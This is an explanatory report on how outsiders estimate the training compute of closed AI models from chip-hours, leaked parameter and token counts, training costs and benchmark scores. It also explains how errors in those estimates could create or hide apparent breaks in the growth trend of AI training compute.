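# How estimated training compute for closed AI models affects the dating of trend breaks

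## What is a break in the training-compute trend, and why does it rest on estimates?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest version. Since about 2010, the training compute of the largest models has grown several-fold each year, and this yearly factor is the growth rate. A break is a point at which the growth rate changes or the level of the trend jumps.

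Breaks matter because compute is one of the two main inputs to AI progress, along with better methods. Ritchie (2026), of Our World in Data, argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the balance between the two affects how fast AI can advance. More compute requires chip factories, data centres and electricity grids, which take time to build, while better methods face far fewer such limits. But since 2023 most leading developers have not disclosed how much compute they use for training, so the recent part of the trend, where any new break would be, consists largely of outsiders' estimates.

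### Exponential growth as a straight line

Suppose training compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by g every year. After t years it is C = C₀ × gᵗ. Taking base-10 logarithms of both sides gives

log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g

which is the equation of a straight line in t, with slope log₁₀ g. One unit on this scale is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. At 4x a year the slope is log₁₀ 4, or 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. The table applies that rate to GPT-3's total.

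| Years after GPT-3 | Training compute at 4x a year (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.5 |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 24.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 24.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 25.3 |

The middle column increases by a larger amount at each step, while the right-hand column increases by 0.6 every time. An analyst can recover the growth rate from a fitted slope by raising ten to the power of that slope.

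Growth rates that look close on such a chart produce large differences in compute within a few years. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026 by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts growth in training compute for leading language models at 5x a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, compared with six months at 4x a year. From the same starting point, five years of growth at the faster rate leads to about three times as much compute. On the logarithmic scale, an estimate three times too high sits 0.48 orders of magnitude above its correct position, whatever the model's size.

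### The public record

Nearly all public work on this trend draws on Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a free database of more than 3,500 machine-learning models going back to 1950. When a developer has published a model's training compute, Epoch's staff enter that figure. Otherwise they estimate it, usually from the hardware and training time or from the size of the model and its data, and sometimes from test scores. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, takes its compute figures from the same database, so its agreement with Epoch on a trend doesn't independently confirm that trend.

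Even a well-documented training-compute total depends on counting rules. Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations and includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that a new one builds on. It records compute for fine-tuning, the later and usually smaller adjustment of a trained model, in a separate column. It counts operations the same regardless of numerical precision, such as 16-bit or 32-bit.

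Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets a criterion such as improving on the best known result, drawing more than 1,000 citations or being widely used. In this report, a frontier model is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, so the threshold rises as models grow. Epoch previously defined frontier models by how far they stood above the average for their period. Using the same data for 2010 to May 2024, it found that frontier training compute grew 3.7x a year under the old definition and 5.3x under the running top ten.

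Under the top-ten rule, an analyst also needs a compute figure to decide whether a model belongs in the top ten. A model with no estimate is left out, however much compute its training used, and a model with an inflated estimate can displace one that belongs there.

### How analysts look for a break

Researchers usually plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date, then fit the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Claiming a break means claiming that a bent or interrupted line describes the points better than a straight one.

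| Fit | What the line may do | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | Keep one slope throughout | 2: starting level, slope |
| Kinked exponential | Change slope at one date, with the two parts meeting there | 4: starting level, two slopes, break date |
| Exponential with a jump | Stop at one date and resume at another level, with another slope | 5: two levels, two slopes, break date |

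In its analysis of models released up to May 2024, Epoch AI compared all three and a hyperbolic curve, in which growth speeds up continuously and so has no break date. Choosing between a kink and a jump changes the estimated growth rate. For the same list of frontier models, estimated recent growth was 3.3x a year with the kinked fit and about 4.4x with the jump.

A bent line can never fit worse than a straight one, because the analyst is free to set the bend to zero. Closeness of fit therefore cannot settle the matter, and analysts add a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a common one. For fits of this kind, and leaving out constants, it is

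BIC = n × ln(S / n) + k × ln n

where n is the number of models, S is the sum of squared distances, k is how many numbers the analyst had to choose, and ln is the natural logarithm. The lower score wins. With 100 models, each extra number costs ln 100, about 4.6 points. A kink brings in two extra numbers, so it has to cut the squared error by about 9% before it beats the straight line; a jump brings in three and has to cut it by about 13%. For notable models as a whole, Epoch's kinked line did not earn its penalty and scored about six points worse than the single exponential.

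Bootstrap resampling estimates how much the result depends on which models happen to be in the list. From a list of n models, a computer draws n at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the line again and records the slope and the break date. Epoch did this 1,000 times for each fit. The range that holds the middle 90% of the results is the 90% confidence interval.

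Growth rates are hard to estimate over short periods. Epoch found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with an interval from 3.7x to 4.6x. For models released after February 2022, a period of just over two years, the central estimate was similar at 4.4x, but the interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, so growth could have slowed or accelerated sharply. Epoch also ruled out any break date that would leave fewer than ten models on either side. This seems a sensible guard against mistaking two or three unusual models for a change in trend, but it means that no break can be detected until ten later models have compute figures.

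Both tools also take the compute figures as given. A resample that includes GPT-4 uses the same estimate for it as the original list. If the estimates are wrong independently of one another, some too high and some too low, the points scatter more and the intervals widen, so the intervals reflect at least part of the error. An error that many estimates share is harder to detect because it moves a whole group of points up or down together and adds little scatter. If the group consists of recent closed models (those whose developers have published neither the total compute nor the details needed to calculate it), the shift can look like a kink or a jump in the trend, and the BIC will favour a model that includes one.

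### The decline in disclosure

This matters because developers no longer publish the training details they once did. An appendix to the GPT-3 paper shows the compute calculation for each version of the model, including the number of parameters (adjustable weights), the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) and the resulting FLOP. Two years later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) could still list the same quantities for GPT-3 and four model families from Google and DeepMind, up to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest, PaLM.

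The change came with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI clearly knew the compute figure, because the report charts performance against training compute, on an axis scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1, and describes predictions made from models trained with a thousandth or less of GPT-4's compute. Readers can see compute relative to GPT-4, but not the absolute amount. The omission soon affected other research. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, gives FLOP figures for every model it evaluated except GPT-4.

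Other developers also began to disclose less, and OpenAI did not return to its earlier practice. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how OpenAI published a full research paper for GPT-3 but scattered system cards, launch posts and model pages for later models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training compute among the areas where companies were most opaque. Some of that fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies rather than changes in behaviour. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that recent comparisons of American and Chinese compute lack full support because US developers have not reported figures. The information needed to estimate compute is often missing too.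 According to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Epoch has a record of the training hardware for only 38% of the closed models on its notable list.

The gaps in compute data are worst for the largest models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It lists only Inflection-2's total as directly reported by the developer. Eight of the models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no number, only a judgement that they must be above the threshold. The gaps have grown since then. Ritchie reports that half of the models she would want to chart lack any estimate, that the missing ones are mostly frontier models, and that almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a crude figure. The estimates that do exist can be off by a factor of 30.

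Partial disclosures are of limited help. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relayed a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them considerably less. This gives an upper limit for most of the models but no total for any of them. As another LessWrong user pointed out in reply, the company's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and those are the ones most likely to count as frontier models.

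A chart of training compute is therefore well supported for earlier years and increasingly conjectural for recent ones, where missing data can make growth appear to level off. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for about three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates real growth because the leading developers stopped reporting. Something similar could be happening with compute. In the second half of 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5x growth a year, the record should have been well above that by then. Either no developer has trained a much larger model, or one has and outsiders have no compute figure for it.

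GPT-5 raises the same difficulty for a single model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT release was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, the long first phase of training, to keep up. According to the article, it fell short and reversed the pattern. That may well be right, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's compute total, so the size of the shortfall is an inference.

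An apparent break in the growth of training compute could be an artefact of the estimates. Recent figures that are too low would show a slowdown that never happened, while figures that are too high would show a false acceleration or hide a real slowdown. Whether a break is an artefact depends on how analysts estimate compute for closed models, how large their errors are likely to be, and how large an error would have to be to change the trend.

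## How is compute calculated from hardware, training time, leaks and costs?

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out the two direct ways to estimate training compute, which it takes largely from an earlier study, *AI and Compute*. The hardware method is

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

and the operation-counting method, in the form that analysts use for language models, is

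training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Both calculations are simple multiplication when the inputs are public. For closed models, the analyst has to fill in at least one input from a leak, a remark about cost or a comparison with other models.

### The hardware formula

Chip count and training time are often combined into chip-hours, so 100 chips running for ten hours make 1,000 chip-hours. Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer lists for the chip. It is higher for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit ones, and on many newer chips it is higher still for 8-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips run below their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how its staff fill gaps in the database, puts typical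 utilization for large runs at 30% to 50%.

Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or days of work by one of Nvidia's V100 chips. The V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. OpenAI did not give the number format, so Epoch assumed 16 bits, as seemed likely for a large company at the time. It also assumed 30% utilization:

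2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilization the total would be two-thirds higher. A wrong guess about the number format can change the estimate more. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, gives the chip and the training time but not the format, and Epoch estimates that this makes the compute figure uncertain by a factor of four.

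Utilization can also fall well outside the typical range. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) cites 48% for BLOOM, an open language model trained on Nvidia's A100 chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on the same type of chip at 21% of peak speed in the main phase, and at 14% and 8% in two shorter phases. The model's developers calculated 5.7 × 10²² FLOP from those rates and about 250,000 A100-hours. An outsider who knew the hours but assumed 30% to 50% utilization would have estimated 1.5 to 2.5 times as much compute.

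A compute estimate based on training time depends partly on which hours are counted. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the main run of the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open model, used around 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime. It estimates that a realistic run with those overheads would occupy 4,096 chips for about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours. The number of operations is the same in both cases, so relative to a peak of about 1,000 trillion operations per second per chip, utilization is 31% with the first count and 21% with the second. An analyst who knows only the size of a cluster and the dates of a run therefore needs to assume a lower utilization than one who has the developer's log of productive hours.

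### Counting operations

The 6 in the other formula is the approximate number of operations needed to train a neural network, per active parameter per token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations.

Two of the inputs, the parameter count and the number of training tokens, are easy to misread. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks (experts), so only the parameters used for each token count. Training tokens include repeats, so text used twice in training counts twice.

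For Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the shortcut formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% higher. The shortcut omits some operations, such as comparisons between tokens in the same passage, which probably explains much of the gap. Epoch prefers to count operations whenever it can, because it then doesn't have to guess utilization, but it rarely has both the parameter count and the token count for closed models.

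### GPT-4 from chips and days

OpenAI has published none of these inputs for GPT-4. Much of the public detail comes from one article, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis in July 2023. Patel and Wong wrote that they gathered the information from many sources. They kept the technical figures for paying subscribers, but the figures soon spread on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). The GitHub user ykk648 (2023) posted a copy of the article the day after it appeared.

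According to that copy, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% utilization, for a total of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Patel and Wong blame the low utilization partly on frequent failures, which forced the run to restart from saved checkpoints, and partly on slow connections between groups of chips.

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and gives training hardware and duration as its method. Its assumptions are visible in another study. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses Epoch's dataset to put GPT-4's training at 57 million A100-hours, which is exactly 25,000 chips for 95 days, the middle of the leaked range. The A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With utilization of about one-third, the calculation is

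57,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch has kept these inputs. *Today's largest data center* (Lee, December 2025) still gave GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days.

The table holds the chip count at 25,000 and varies the other two uncertain inputs. The middle columns use the leaked utilization, and the outer columns use Epoch's typical range.

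| Training time | 30% utilization | 32% | 36% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 days | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

Without a figure for utilization, the leaked figures for chips and training days would support any estimate from 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The precision of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimate therefore comes from the leaked utilization.

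### GPT-4 from parameters and tokens

The same article also contains the inputs for the other formula. GPT-4 is said to have about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, divided among 16 experts of about 111 billion each plus about 55 billion shared parameters. Each token passes through two experts, so the active parameters come to 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion, which Patel and Wong round to 280 billion. They put the training data at about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats: the model read the text twice and the code four times. The result is

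6 × 2.8 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹³ = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is within 5% of Epoch's value. Two formulas that share no inputs seem to agree, which would normally be good evidence. For an open model, the chip-hours and model size come from separate records, so an error in either should make the two estimates disagree.

Here the agreement is much weaker evidence, because both sets of inputs come from the same article. If Patel and Wong's sources were wrong or guessing, both calculations could be wrong. The utilization range also looks as if someone derived it from the total. Running 25,000 A100 chips at full speed would produce 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days and 6.1 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. Dividing the leaked total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ by those numbers gives 32% and 35%, almost exactly the published range. The leaked total is also almost exactly what 277 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens produce. If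 someone did calculate the utilization this way, the hardware calculation only reproduces the estimate from parameters and tokens, so the two would match automatically. We can't tell from the article whether that happened.

Without an independent measurement of utilization, the only remaining test is whether the implied value is plausible, and a wide range of token counts would pass. With 280 billion active parameters, any token count from about 11 trillion to 20 trillion would imply utilization between 30% and 50% for some training time in the leaked range. So the cross-check would probably reveal a threefold error in the token count, but not a 40% error.

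Other reports from the time add little. The Decoder had already reported a claim by George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total, which is close to the later figure. But Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the software library PyTorch, remarked that he might have heard the same and that such information gets passed around, so the two reports may share an origin. The reports also differ on the model's structure, which affects compute more than total size does. If each token passed through two of Hotz's larger experts, GPT-4 would have at least 440 billion active parameters, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistakenly using all 1.8 trillion parameters in the calculation would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

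Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 is a reasonable reading of the best account available, though Epoch says that it rests on secondhand reporting. Other estimates depend on this figure. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch's estimate. Epoch rounded this up to 1.0 × 10²⁵ because the company had reported that much for the weaker Inflection-2.

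### From a cost to a range

Some developers will give a rough cost even when they won't discuss chips or parameters. Dividing the cost by a price per chip-hour gives the chip-hours, and the hardware formula does the rest:

training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

The best-known case is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The One Useful Thing newsletter post *A new generation of AIs* at first placed the model in a new generation trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic then told the author that the model would not be considered a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used this cost to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a central value of 3.4 × 10²⁵.

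To see where a range that wide comes from, suppose that Anthropic spent $40 million on Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour and trained at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers. The spending buys 20 million chip-hours. The H100 peaks at about 1,000 trillion operations per second in that format, so the total is 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 8-bit numbers, the peak is twice as high. The table changes one assumption at a time, then all of them together. These inputs are illustrative and are not Epoch's published assumptions.

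| Assumption | Values | Low result (FLOP) | High result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $30 million or $50 million | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Price per H100-hour | $3 or $1.50 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilization | 30% or 50% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| All four together | | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

No single assumption changes the result by more than a factor of two, but together they produce estimates that differ by up to a factor of 11. The lowest estimate matches Epoch's. The highest is slightly above 10²⁶, which the other half of Anthropic's statement rules out. That half may be more useful, because it gives a direct limit on compute and requires no assumption about prices.

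The rental price is hard to determine. Epoch AI used $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour in its study of OpenAI's 2024 spending, and $1.90 to $2.20 for xAI's Grok 4. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that large customers can pay substantially less than the public price. They judged the price for a three-year commitment to be the best guide, even for developers who rent for a shorter time.

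A developer that owns its chips pays no rent for them, so its cost is the value the chips lose during the run plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues found that costs calculated from cloud prices are, on average, about twice as high as costs calculated this way. For GPT-4, they calculated an ownership cost of about $40 million, while Patel and Wong arrived at $63 million by assuming $1 per A100-hour. Someone who knew only the $40 million figure and divided it by $1 per A100-hour would get 40 million chip-hours, 30% fewer than Epoch assumes.

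The public training bill for Meta's OPT-175B shows how much error can come from calculating compute from cost. The model's logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. From the chip-hours, Cottier and colleagues estimated a cost of $1.5 million using cloud prices and $700,000 using the ownership method. An analyst working backwards from the actual bill would have overestimated the chip-hours by about a third using cloud prices and by a factor of 2.8 using the ownership method.

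The estimate also depends on what the developer includes in the "cost to train". Cottier and colleagues estimate that all the compute used to develop a model, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. If Anthropic's figure of a few tens of millions of dollars covered experiments as well, the final run probably used less than half the compute that the formula gives. If the figure also included salaries, the final run used even less.

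Epoch used the same method for Mistral Large, estimating 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a known training cost and the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost identical to that of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch's central estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from test scores. It is close to the 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the range is so wide that many other values would also have fit.

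### Clusters in public view: Grok-3 and GPT-4.5

Very large clusters are hard to hide, and some owners discuss them publicly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which made it the first model in Epoch's data above 10²⁶. Elon Musk had said that its pretraining used 100,000 H100 chips and ten times the compute of Grok-2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. R&D World gives a reported total of around 200 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on 100,000 chips. At 40% utilization, that is 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 5.8 × 10²⁶ with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch's estimate lies between the two. Ten times Epoch's estimate for Grok-2 would be 3.0 × 10²⁶. The public statements therefore support a total of a few times 10²⁶ FLOP, but not a precise figure. In its work on Grok 4, which builds on the Grok-3 figures, Epoch calls xAI's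 statements "often vague".

OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4.5, so Epoch estimated the size of the cluster and the training time. From satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate, it put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. It estimated that training took 90 to 165 days. Epoch used these ranges to estimate spending, explaining that it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about total FLOP. Converting the ranges to FLOP anyway, at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with both inputs low and 5.7 × 10²⁶ with both high.

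Epoch's mid-2025 list of large models, however, puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently inferred from its test scores. The hardware evidence suggests two to nine times as much. The cluster estimate could be too high, since OpenAI may have used only part of the site for this run or left chips idle for long periods. Even so, for one of the largest models of its time, the choice of method can move the point on the chart by 0.3 to 0.95 orders of magnitude.

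### GPT-5 from its price and speed

When a developer reveals neither hardware nor training cost, customers can still see a model's price per token and how fast it responds. These are partial clues because both depend partly on the number of active parameters.

A fast response suggests a model with fewer active parameters, because chips have to read those parameters from memory to produce each token. An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes per second, so eight together can read 24 trillion. On those eight chips, a model with a trillion parameters, all active and stored at two bytes each, needs 2 trillion bytes per token and can produce at most 12 tokens per second for one user. With 100 billion parameters, the limit is 120 tokens per second.

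The link is weak for mixture-of-experts models because a server handles many users at once and their tokens go to different experts, so the chips may have to read most of the model at every step. Price is also an unreliable guide to active parameters. In the leaked account, GPT-4 cost OpenAI three times as much to run as the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, although it had only 1.6 times as many active parameters. Patel and Wong attributed the difference to larger clusters and lower utilization. An outsider who assumed that cost is proportional to active parameters would have estimated 525 billion for GPT-4, almost twice the leaked number. Outsiders also see only the price, which includes an unknown profit margin.

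For GPT-5, Epoch's estimate along these lines is about 100 billion active parameters and at least 30 trillion training tokens, for a total of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The token count is the weaker of the two inputs, because neither price nor speed depends on how long a developer trained the model. The minimum values give

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which leaves about 3 × 10²⁵ to explain. Some of it may be additional pretraining data; at 60 trillion tokens, pretraining alone would take 3.6 × 10²⁵. The rest is reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

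Outsiders know very little about how much compute developers use after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models received about 100 times more compute in pretraining than afterwards, until new techniques for training reasoning models arrived around September 2024. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. If GPT-5 saw only 30 trillion tokens in pretraining, reinforcement learning would have to use almost twice as much compute as pretraining. At 60 trillion tokens, it would have to use about 40% as much.

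Chip-hours are also a poor guide to compute in this phase. *EngGPT2* reports that the model spends much of the phase generating text a few tokens at a time, which leaves the chips badly underused. An analyst who assumed normal pretraining utilization for those hours would overestimate the compute.

Epoch argues that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and got better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another large pretraining run. The certainty of that ranking depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is used. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-5's estimated 5 × 10²⁵ is only about a fifth lower, and doubling the guess for GPT-5's pretraining tokens would reverse the order. If the cluster-based range for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 used 2.5 to 11 times less compute, and most plausible errors in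 its token count would not change the ranking.

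## How is compute inferred from benchmark scores?

Developers that publish nothing about chips, parameters or training data still publish test scores. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an analyst can work backwards from a closed model's scores to the compute that would normally produce them. This is benchmark imputation, which Epoch AI regards as more speculative than direct calculation. Its procedure has four steps:

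1. Collect scores on tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), both for the closed models and for reference models, whose training compute is known.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve to the reference models' scores, with the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the closed model's score, and read off the compute.
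4. Take the median of these readings.

### Reading compute from a curve

The S shape comes from Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. Scores start near the level of random guessing, climb as compute increases, and flatten as models run out of questions to get wrong. A common formula for such a curve is

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

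where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, m is the midpoint of the climb and k is its steepness. Imputation solves this for x:

x = m + (1 ÷ k) × ln[(score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − score)]

The compute estimate is very sensitive to small differences in score near the floor or the ceiling. On a test with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and k = 1, raising a score from 62.5% to 65.5% increases the estimate by a factor of 1.4, while raising it from 95% to 98% increases it by a factor of nine. Tests on which the leading models score close to the ceiling are therefore of little use for estimating those models' compute.

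Epoch AI found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 51%. The third column below uses a straight line with that slope, drawn through Llama's score, as a simple substitute for the fitted curve. The last column gives the values from Epoch's list of large models, which are based on many tests.

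| Closed model | GPQA Diamond score | Compute from this test alone (FLOP) | Epoch's imputed value (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | 45% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 56% | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the single test gives a compute estimate almost three times Epoch's. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because the standard errors of these four scores are between 1.8 and 3 points, enough to move an estimate by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 in either direction.

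The estimate also depends on the version of the model tested. Google's September 2024 update of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58%, 13 points more than the February version, which would imply 12 times as much compute. Google has not disclosed what training the update involved, but better fine-tuning is a much more likely explanation than a twelvefold increase in compute.

Taking the median limits the influence of any one unusual test. The 2023 study also found that overall scores on broad collections of tasks follow compute much more closely than scores on individual tasks. But if a developer has found a way to get better results on most tests from the same compute, most of the curves will overestimate the compute, and so will the median.

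### Choosing the reference models

Imputation is accurate only if the closed model turned compute into scores as efficiently as the reference models did. Because training methods and data improve, using older reference models overestimates the compute of newer closed models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Drawing the line through GPT-4 instead of Llama 3.1 405B would put Claude 3 Opus at 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 20 times its listed value. Yet according to Epoch AI, the two models are known to have used similar amounts of compute.

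To reduce this problem, Epoch fitted a curve to Meta's Llama 3 family alone and kept only reference models that were at least as efficient, meaning that they scored at least as well as the curve would predict from their compute. This restriction may not be strict enough, because Epoch thought closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably more efficient than Llama 3. If they were also more efficient than the average reference model, their imputed compute is too high.

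Epoch AI's list has other values of this kind, including 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, Epoch combined benchmark scores with evidence about hardware. When it compared Chinese and other models using data from January 2025, it imputed compute for 11 models but kept the values out of its main database because they were more speculative than most. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch also used a wide range for GPT-4o's compute, from 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

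### Testing the method on models of known compute

Epoch AI checked the method by leave-one-out cross-validation. It removed a model of known compute from the reference set, refitted the curves, and compared the imputed value with the true one. It also removed all three Llama 3 models at once.

| Model | Removed from the fit | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
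| DeepSeek-V2 | This model | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | This model | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | This model | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | This model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 family | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1x too low |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 family | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2x too high |
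| Llama 3 405B | Llama 3 family | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2x too high |

Over all data points, the average error was a factor of 2.2 (0.34 orders of magnitude), with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0 (up to 0.70 orders of magnitude). The imputed values for the four closed models in the earlier table differ by at most a factor of 2.4, close to the average error, so the method is of little use for determining which of them used the most compute.

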